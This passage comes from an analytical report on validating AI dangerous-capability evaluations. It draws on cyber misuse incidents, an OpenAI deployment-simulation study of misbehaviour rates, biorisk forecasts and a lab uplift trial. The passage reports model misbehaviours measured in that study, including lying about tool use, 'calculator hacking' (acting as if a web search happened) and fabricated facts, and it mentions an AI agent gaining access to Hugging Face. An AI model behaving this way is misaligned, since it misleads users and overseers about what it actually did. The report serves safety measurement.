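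Researchers could also look only at flagged models that have no safeguards. Feng and colleagues study the medical version of this method, which monitors only untreated patients. These are mostly patients with a low predicted risk, so the results are generally biased. The method still works if, among patients with the same prediction, the decision to treat is unrelated to how they would have fared without treatment. It can also detect changes over time if the bias stays constant. Neither condition seems likely to hold for AI models, because developers presumably put the strongest safeguards on the flagged models that worry them most, and they revise those safeguards often.

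### Cyber flags and incidents in 2025 and 2026

Attackers have now used AI models often enough that there are real cyber incidents to compare with flags. The clearest flags are OpenAI's two Critical ratings, for Astra in September 2026 and for GPT-6 Cyber in November. An analyst would have to decide whether OpenAI's lower High rating also counts, and which findings by other companies are equivalent. Over the same two years, companies, journalists and the FBI reported these incidents, among others:

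- In September 2025, Anthropic discovered an espionage campaign in which a group it believed to be sponsored by China used Claude against roughly 30 institutions, according to Blaze Media's *'Unprecedented': AI company documents startling discovery after thwarting 'sophisticated' cyberattack*.
- In April and May 2026, an operation called Zerofot, which used both OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, collected nearly 3,000 working access keys, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers turn to AI for help identifying files worth stealing* (2026).
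- In late June 2026, a suspected ransomware operator used Claude Sonnet 4.6 during intrusions into six organisations, including an Australian energy utility, according to the same article.
- In the summer of 2026, an AI agent linked to OpenAI gained access to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently without intending to harm particular targets, according to RMF24's *Google alarmuje*.
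- In November 2026, the FBI warned that attackers had been using an AI hacking tool against government, healthcare, energy and other organisations since at least August, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026).
- In the same month, Google reported the first case it had seen of attackers using AI to find and exploit software flaws with no human in the loop, according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026).

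Most of these incidents don't fit the two-by-two table, because only the June intrusions involve a single named version of a model. The system Google found was connected to several leading models and some that ran locally, so an analyst could not assign the harm to one of them. Zerofot used products from two companies.

Five of the six incidents began before OpenAI gave its first Critical rating. If only Critical ratings count as flags, those five are misses and the hit rate is at most one in six. If High ratings also count, the hit rate could be quite different, because some attackers may have used models rated High. The hit rate would therefore depend more on the analyst's definition of a flag than on the quality of the evaluations.

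The record of flagged models is also very short. Astra had been flagged for at most two and a half months by mid-November, or about 0.2 model-years. Even if nobody had used it in an attack during that time, the rate could still be as high as 15 incidents a year by the rule of three.

Above all, there are no comparable unflagged models. A fair comparison requires flagged and unflagged models with similar ability, use, access and safeguards, but in practice these vary together. Astra is far newer than the models used in the 2025 campaign. OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Cyber to a small group of vetted customers, so if it leads to fewer incidents than Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most likely reason is its restricted access. Safeguards affect the record for other models too. In one of the June intrusions, Claude refused for a time to continue, so these incidents reflect what attackers could do despite its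 refusals.

Nobody has counted the harmless cases either, and even a perfect list of incidents would fill in only the harmful half of the table. A complete list of harmless cases would have to cover the open models that people run on their own computers, where no developer can see what happens. Without that list, an analyst can't calculate the false-alarm rate, or the factual support and odds ratio that depend on it.

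Using calendar months as cases avoids having to trace each incident to a model. Google counted 22 zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws that have no fix yet) in August 2026, compared with a monthly average of eight in 2025. The increase is too large to be chance if the incidents are independent, and AI may well have contributed to it. But August came before the first Critical rating, so it would count as unflagged if months are flagged only after a model receives that rating. Software, attackers and defenders also changed over the same period, and we can't observe how many exploits there would have been without AI.

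An incident that involves AI might have happened without it. Google's analysts wrote that "the mechanics of the intrusions remain the same", although AI increases their speed and scale. Other incidents cause damage without requiring any dangerous capability. For example, criminals have stolen access to companies' AI accounts and run up charges of up to $1 million. A definition of harm based on economic damage alone would include these thefts.

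Finally, none of these reports describes damage anywhere near what OpenAI defines as severe harm, so the analyst still has no recorded incidents on that scale.

### Forecasting misbehaviour, where outcomes are plentiful

Predictions are much easier to check when the outcome is common. In a June 2026 OpenAI paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues try to forecast how often a new model will misbehave in ordinary use.

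The team starts with real conversations between users and an earlier model, after removing identifying details. They keep each conversation up to one of the user's messages and have the new model write the next reply. Another AI model then grades the replies for 20 categories of misbehaviour, such as hateful content, fabricated facts and lying about the use of tools. The share of replies in each category is the forecast. After the new model's release, the team grades real conversations with it in the same way and compares the rates. The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

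Across 60 combinations of category and release, the correlation between forecast and observed rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The team also compared the simulation with OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a conventional evaluation built from prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Where a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for Challenging Prompts. With smaller changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16. The samples are small, but they suggest that a test made of unusually difficult prompts can be a poor guide to what happens in ordinary use. Many dangerous-capability evaluations also use unusually difficult tasks.

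The simulation did less well against the much simpler method of predicting that each rate will be the same as for the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average error was not lower, and a test of whether it was better overall gave a p-value of 0.66. The average depends heavily on a few common kinds of misbehaviour. If the fabricated facts category had been excluded, the simulation would have had the lower average error.

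Some kinds of misbehaviour are over 100 times as common as others, and any forecast that gets this broad pattern right will have a high correlation, like the 0.91 above. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation's forecast and 0.87 for a forecast that uses the previous model's rates.

The simulation gave the better forecast in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. This is encouraging, since forecasts are most valuable when something changes. But nobody knows before a release which rates will change, so a developer could not use this result to decide which forecast to trust in a particular category.

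The following forecasts for GPT-5.4 show how much the choice of measure matters, even with plentiful data. Rates are per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | Previous model | Forecast | Observed | Error as a ratio | Error as a difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 | 0.03 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 | 0.20 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.04 | 0.01 |

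In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast of how often this happens was too low by a factor of 21, the worst ratio in the study, and it predicted a fall when the rate tripled. The absolute error was only about 0.03 percentage points. The forecast for fabricated facts was off by a factor of only 2.5, but it missed about 195 incidents per 100,000 replies, nearly six times as many as the calculator hacking forecast missed. Williams and colleagues care more about large ratio errors, because these change how common a problem is expected to be. They attribute most of the error for calculator hacking to differences between the simulation and the real system, which they think better engineering could reduce.

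Zero counts are a problem here too, because they can make a ratio infinite. To avoid this, the team adds half an incident to each count and one to the number of replies, so no incidents in 100,000 replies becomes a rate of about 0.5 per 100,000. This adjustment matters little when other rates are in the hundreds, but it can greatly change the ratio for a very rare category.

The team also searched about 700,000 real replies for new kinds of misbehaviour and found none for GPT-5.4. The rule of three would put the upper limit on the rate of any one new kind at about 0.0004%. But the team assumed that its search would reliably find a new kind only if it appeared at least ten times, and allowed for up to ten such kinds. These cautious assumptions raised the limit to about 0.003%.

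People outside OpenAI can't use its private conversations, so *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) repeated the exercise with about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The correlation fell to 0.65, and 95% of forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the observed rate. Older chat data rarely include agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks with tools, and the errors were about 37 times larger for misbehaviour associated with them. Cyberattacks by AI agents resemble these conversations even less.

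Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the simulation can easily miss rare failures. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of 1 million has about a 10% chance of including one.

Deployment simulation also predicts behaviour rather than harm. A fabricated fact counts the same whether the user spots it immediately or bases a serious decision on it, and a reply that helps with violent wrongdoing counts even if nobody acts on it. The study does not follow users after the conversation, so it cannot estimate P(H | F), even for minor harms.

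## Evidence from biology: expert forecasts and laboratory trials

Because no AI-assisted epidemic is on record, the best substitutes for outcome data in biology are forecasts of the harm and trials of the skills that could lead to it. Some forecasts are conditional on a specific test result, so we can put them directly into the formulas for the three measures.

### Forecasts conditional on a test result

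Williams, Righetti and colleagues surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records for *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, a July 2025 study for the Forecasting Research Institute. They asked how likely it was that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. Respondents forecast the overall risk, then the risk if AI had reached various capabilities by early 2026. One of these capabilities was matching the best of several teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. The median expert put the yearly risk at 0.3% overall and at 1.5% if AI matched the best team.

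If passing the test counts as the flag, the risk of harm after a flag is 1.5%. That is five times the base rate, P(H), of 0.3%, and 1.2 percentage points above it. These two comparisons are not the relative risk and the risk difference, because the base rate already includes the possibility that AI would pass. Factual support is easier to calculate because it needs only the odds of harm before and after the flag. The odds rise from 0.3/99.7 to 1.5/98.5, a factor of 5.06, which gives factual support of 4.06/6.06, or about 0.67.

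We need q, the expert's probability that AI would pass the test, to calculate the other two measures. The risk without a flag is (0.3% − q × 1.5%) / (1 − q).

| Probability of passing | Risk without a flag | Relative risk | Risk difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 0.30% | 5 | 1.2 |
| 5% | 0.24% | 6.3 | 1.26 |
| 10% | 0.17% | 9 | 1.33 |
| 15% | 0.09% | 17 | 1.41 |
| 20% | 0% | Infinite | 1.5 |

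Nobody can coherently hold both forecasts and also think that AI is more than 20% likely to pass, because the risk without a flag would then have to be negative. Many respondents probably put the chance at 20% or lower, since the abstract of *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the median respondent did not expect AI to pass until after 2030. For any probability up to 20%, the risk difference is between 1.2 and 1.5 percentage points, but the relative risk could be anything from 5 upwards.

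The median forecasts before and after the test result may come from different experts, so the comparisons above can misstate how much a typical expert's forecast changed. Suppose the result raises three experts' forecasts from 0.1% to 1.5%, from 0.3% to 0.36% and from 1% to 2%. The median forecast rises from 0.3% to 1.5%, a ratio of 5. But the experts' own ratios are 15, 1.2 and 2, so the median ratio is only 2. A survey can avoid this problem by reporting the median of respondents' own ratios and differences as well as the median forecasts.

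A conditional forecast also doesn't isolate the effect of the capability itself. Someone asked to imagine AI passing a hard virology test several years early may reasonably infer that AI is advancing quickly in general, and raise their forecast partly for that reason.

The forecasts about safeguards are more useful for decisions because they keep the capability fixed. Experts were asked to assume that AI had enabled half of non-experts to synthesise a live influenza virus. Their median risk forecast was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against jailbreaking (prompts that get around a model's refusals) and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders. This reduction of 0.85 percentage points, or 68%, removes about nine-tenths of the increase over the overall risk of 0.3%. For an epidemic that kills at least 100,000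 people, it represents at least 850 fewer expected deaths a year. If the forecast is right, years in which an evaluation flags the capability and these measures are in place would have hardly more risk than average, so the predictive value of a good evaluation could again be underestimated.

Working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, the Forecasting Research Institute found that OpenAI's o3 model had met the condition about the virology test by April 2025, when it already matched a top team. An expert who stood by both forecasts should then have raised their estimate of the risk from 0.3% to 1.5%. The institute thinks AI had probably also met another condition, strong performance on long questions about biological threats. If the two results were independent, a second likelihood ratio of about 5 would raise the risk to about 7%, but they largely reflect the same underlying ability.

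### What novices achieved in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial by the nonprofit Active Site that tested whether AI models of that generation help beginners. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, worked on tasks that model how to build a virus from its genetic sequence. Of the participants, 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off, and the other 76 could use only the internet. Both groups had a fully equipped laboratory and a list of goals, but no protocols and no teacher. The assessors did not know which group a sample came from.

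The main outcome was whether participants completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a type of virus used in research.

| Outcome | Internet only | With AI | Ratio | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 0.79 | −1.4 |
| Cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 | 13.6 |
| Cell culture, regular attenders only | 62.5% | 79.7% | 1.28 | 17.2 |

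Only nine people succeeded at the core tasks, so the result is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio is 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it. The approximate interval for the difference is −10 to 7 percentage points. We can also calculate factual support by treating access to AI as the evidence and success as the hypothesis. Four of the nine people who succeeded had AI, as did 73 of the 144 who failed, which gives −0.07. This number is hard to use because it depends on the researchers' decision to give AI to half the participants.

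Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rate they observed without AI, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. The standard sample-size formula requires about 320 people per group to detect a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%, but only about 50 to detect a rise from 5% to 25%. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence that mid-2025 models did not transform what novices could do, but poor evidence about whether they helped a little.

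There are signs that AI helped people make progress on the tasks. After seeing the data, the researchers fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together and estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that the effect was positive. They also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. People with AI finished the cell culture task about six days earlier on average. A longer trial might have turned some of this progress into completed tasks, but the step results and the pooled estimate deserve less weight than the main outcome, which the researchers had registered in advance.

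Several patterns in the participants' records may explain why the effect was small. The models gave useful step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but they often got the sequences wrong when people had to choose DNA fragments and reagents. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Heavier AI users did no better at cell culture than lighter users, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph to a model.

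The trial could overstate or understate how well attackers would do. The organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, and nobody had to connect the tasks into a complete project, so real novices would face more obstacles than participants in either group did. But a determined attacker may have more than eight weeks and may be better at getting answers from a model. Developers have also released several generations of models since August 2025. Earlier hands-on studies had at most about ten participants or covered short tasks, and nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models.

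AI makes a much larger difference when the work stays on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that, across eight sets of biosecurity-related tasks, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The models often scored higher working alone than the novices did using them, so the novices were not getting all the available help even before any laboratory work. Anthropic's planning trial falls in between, with a multiple of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4. The designs differ too much for a strict comparison, but the uplift seems to shrink as the task gets closer to producing a pathogen.

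These results also show that whether a model is flagged depends on the test. Participants in the Active Site trial could use o3, the model that had passed the virology condition. An evaluator using the question set would have flagged o3, but one who required a clear improvement in the laboratory would not have. Based on the median forecasts, the first evaluator would have estimated the risk at 1.5%.

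### From laboratory skill to epidemic risk

The Forecasting Research Institute also asked what a laboratory result would imply about epidemics. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before the results of the Active Site trial were known, and 65 of them again about three months later (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

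| Median forecast of success on the core tasks | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Every group expected AI to help people in the lab, but forecasters overestimated how much, and the virologists were furthest from the actual rates. Experts in the earlier study had underestimated how well AI would do on the virology test, expecting it to take years longer than it did to score highly. Both errors suggest that forecasters were too quick to assume that a high score means practical help, in which case the 1.5% is also too high.

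Before learning the results, respondents gave a median probability of 0.3% to a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. They also estimated this risk under different hypothetical results from a repeat of the trial in 2026 with newer models. The median was 0.7% if 25% of the AI group and 5% of the internet group succeeded, 1.3% if half of the participants succeeded, and 0.3% if only 5% succeeded.

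In this case, the 0.3% is close to a true risk without a flag, because it assumes a trial in which AI gives no large uplift. The relative risk for a result of 25% against 5% is therefore about 2.3, and the risk difference is 0.4 percentage points. Rounding alone means the relative risk could be anywhere from about 1.9 to 3. Factual support now needs more information than the other two measures, because it depends on how likely such a result was. It is about 0.40 if the result was very unlikely, but only 0.17 if the result was as likely as not. Respondents to the second survey expected a success rate with AI of 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030, so 0.40 is probably nearer to what they believed.

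A fivefold gain in skill thus became roughly a doubling of risk. This makes sense if much of the risk doesn't depend on what novices can do. The definition of the harm includes accidental leaks from laboratories, for example, and some attackers already have the skills. Suppose that a share k of the original risk rises in proportion to novices' success and the rest stays the same. For the total to rise 2.33-fold when success rises fivefold,

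1 − k + 5k = 2.33

so k is about one-third. The forecast for a 50% success rate gives nearly the same answer, 0.37. Put in terms of differences, each extra percentage point of success adds about 0.02 points of risk, both from 5% to 25% and from 5% to 50%. The respondents seem to have treated better-trained novices as an additional route to an epidemic, the mechanism for which a risk difference carries over better than a ratio.

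Their answers are not entirely consistent. Before the results, the median respondent expected 27% of the AI group to succeed in 2025 and put the overall risk at 0.3%, but when asked to assume a 25% success rate in 2026, the median answer was 0.7%. As in the earlier study, medians for different questions need not agree. Only 5.2% succeeded, far below the median forecast. After learning this, nearly half of the respondents (30 of 65) left their forecast of an outbreak unchanged, while 26 lowered it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

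### Why the later panel still said 0.3%

The later survey's median of 0.3% is surprising, because o3 had by then already met the virology condition that was supposed to raise the risk to 1.5%. The two panels had different members and a different mix of experts and generalist forecasters, so any direct comparison is uncertain. But the general forecasters in the first study gave similar answers to the experts, so the larger number of superforecasters in the second doesn't obviously explain the lower figure. Chance is not a very good explanation either, because at least three-quarters of the later panel gave a figure below 1.5%, even though the middle half of their forecasts spanned a 200-fold range, from 0.005% to 1%.

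The changed definition of harm makes the gap harder to explain. The later survey also counted outbreaks that cause $1 trillion in damage, even if fewer than 100,000 people die, and a broader definition can only raise the probability of the harm.

Safeguards could account for part of it. The experts in the first study thought that strong protections and mandatory screening would bring the risk down to 0.4%, and some protections had since been tightened, for example by Anthropic with Claude Opus 4. But the 0.4% estimate assumed both measures, so a forecaster relying on it would also have had to expect governments to require screening by 2028.

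A simpler possibility is that people thought less of the test once AI had passed it. In early 2025, a forecaster might have imagined that any AI able to match top virologists could also guide a beginner through an experiment. When o3 passed and no such ability was apparent, the forecaster could keep the 0.3% estimate and conclude that the test was a weaker signal than it had seemed. Some respondents may also not have known about the result. To find out, the institute would have to ask the original 46 experts again, and their new forecasts would directly test whether the 1.5% estimate was meaningful.

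### Righetti's model of lone attackers

In both surveys, respondents forecast the risk of an epidemic directly from a test result. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, breaks that forecast into parts, using case studies of past attacks, interviews, surveys and comparisons with other rare events. The harm is an epidemic with more than 10,000 excess deaths within three years, caused deliberately by one person or a group of up to five. The death threshold is lower than in the surveys, but the range of causes is much narrower because the model excludes accidents, states and larger groups.

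The flag requires both a randomised trial showing that AI enables a further 10% of people with a science or engineering degree to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza, and an expert panel's judgement that AI helps to produce satisfactory attack plans. Righetti then estimates how many people could make a virus and how many of them would try.

| | Biology PhDs | Science and engineering graduates | Others |
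|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make a virus, baseline | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Could make a virus, with AI | 40% | 11% | 1% |
| Would try each year, baseline | 0.3 per million | 0.03 per million | 0.01 per million |
| Would try each year, with AI | 0.3 per million | 0.06 per million | 0.02 per million |

In the model, about 89,000 people could make a virus without being caught or stopped in the baseline, and 981,000 could with AI. Multiplying each number by that group's rate of attempts, and then by a 20% chance that the virus spreads into an epidemic, gives a yearly risk of 0.15% in the baseline and about 1.0% with AI.

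The number of capable people rises elevenfold but the risk only about sevenfold, even under the assumption that graduates and others would also try twice as often. Most of the people who gain the skill belong to the groups least likely to use it. An evaluator who reported only the increase in capable people would therefore overstate the increase in risk. The follow-up survey shows the same pattern much more strongly.

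The full report gives the author's estimates as 0.15% and 1.0%, but a summary on GovAI's page for *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* gives 0.1% and 0.6%. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the full report, and their median estimates were also 0.1% and 0.6%.

| Estimate | Baseline | With AI | Relative risk | Risk difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author, full report | 0.15% | 1.0% | 6.7 | 0.85 |
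| Reviewers' median, full report | 0.1% | 0.6% | 6 | 0.5 |
| Author, website summary | 0.1% | 0.6% | 6 | 0.5 |

The website summary has no date, so it is unclear whether its 0.1% to 0.6% is an earlier draft or a revision. Until GovAI clarifies this, it is better to cite the full report's 0.15% to 1.0% as Righetti's own estimate, because readers can check it against the published parameters. The choice between the two sets affects the risk difference much more than the relative risk. Factual support would be at most 0.74 with one set or 0.72 with the other, if the flag was unlikely to begin with.

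The uncertainty within each estimate is far larger than the gap between the versions. Righetti's 90% intervals run from 0.02% to 1.4% in the baseline and from 0.15% to about 13% with AI. Comparing the low ends gives a relative risk of 7.5 and a risk difference of 0.13 percentage points, while comparing the high ends gives a relative risk of about 9 and a risk difference of about 11 points. The real uncertainty about the ratio is wider than this, because the inputs need not all be low or high together. But some inputs, such as the chance that a virus spreads, cancel out of the ratio while still affecting the difference.

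The first part of Righetti's test would probably not flag the mid-2025 AI models. The Active Site trial found a change of −1.4 points, and even the upper end of its interval, about 7 points, is below the required 10. Its participants matched the middle column of the model fairly well, but its tasks were easier than synthesising influenza. In the trial, 6.6% of people without AI completed the core tasks, while in the model 1% of graduates could already make a virus.

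The forecasts and the model give different estimates of how much risk rises with laboratory success. In the follow-up survey, each extra point of success added about 0.02 points of risk. In Righetti's model, a gain of 10 points among graduates goes with a 0.85-point increase in risk, about four times as much per point. Part of the gap must arise because the model also raises the skills of the other two groups and the rate of attempts.

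Where the sources agree, the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the sources are not fully independent. Righetti also co-authored the first forecasting study and the Active Site trial, and the Forecasting Research Institute helped run the survey of reviewers. Those reviewers saw Righetti's estimates when they answered, which may have moved their answers closer to the same range.

### A comparison from cyber benchmarks

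In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, a cybersecurity study, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked experts to estimate risk based on which test tasks an AI could solve. The researchers used five tasks from Cybench, a set of hacking challenges ranked by how long the fastest human team needed. For each task, the experts assumed that it was the hardest one the AI could solve and estimated the chance that a criminal group attacking a large American company would succeed in creating and deploying malware. The experts worked alone first, then discussed their answers and revised them.

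| AI available to the group | Chance of success | Ratio to baseline | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | n/a | n/a |
| Models of early 2025 | 30–35% | 1.2–1.4 | 5–10 |
| A model that solves the hardest tasks | 40–65% | 1.6–2.6 | 15–40 |

Only seven experts answered every question, and Murray and colleagues excluded two of them for misreading what was asked. The experts worked in two groups, which came to different conclusions. For a task that took the fastest human team 42 minutes, the revised estimates ran from 35% to 45% in one group and from 27% to 28% in the other. Members of the first group thought that many criminals lack technical skill and would gain a lot from a model that could do the task. Those in the second thought that hacking puzzles are too tidy to provide much evidence about real malware, which involves many connected problems. This is the same dispute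 as the one about virology questions and laboratory work, and better scores on more puzzles would not settle it. Murray and colleagues recommend uplift studies instead, because they measure the step in question more directly.

Some of the disagreement came from the wording. Participants asked whether the model could solve the task once or consistently, and what defences the company had. In their later general method, Murray and colleagues specify that the model solves the hardest task more than nine times out of ten and usually fails at anything harder.

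The experts estimated only one step of the attack and assumed that the criminals had already got into the company's systems. If AI changed nothing else and the criminals had a 10% chance of getting through all the other steps, a gain of 15 to 40 percentage points in their chance of creating the malware would add only 1.5 to 4 points to the chance that an attempt succeeds.
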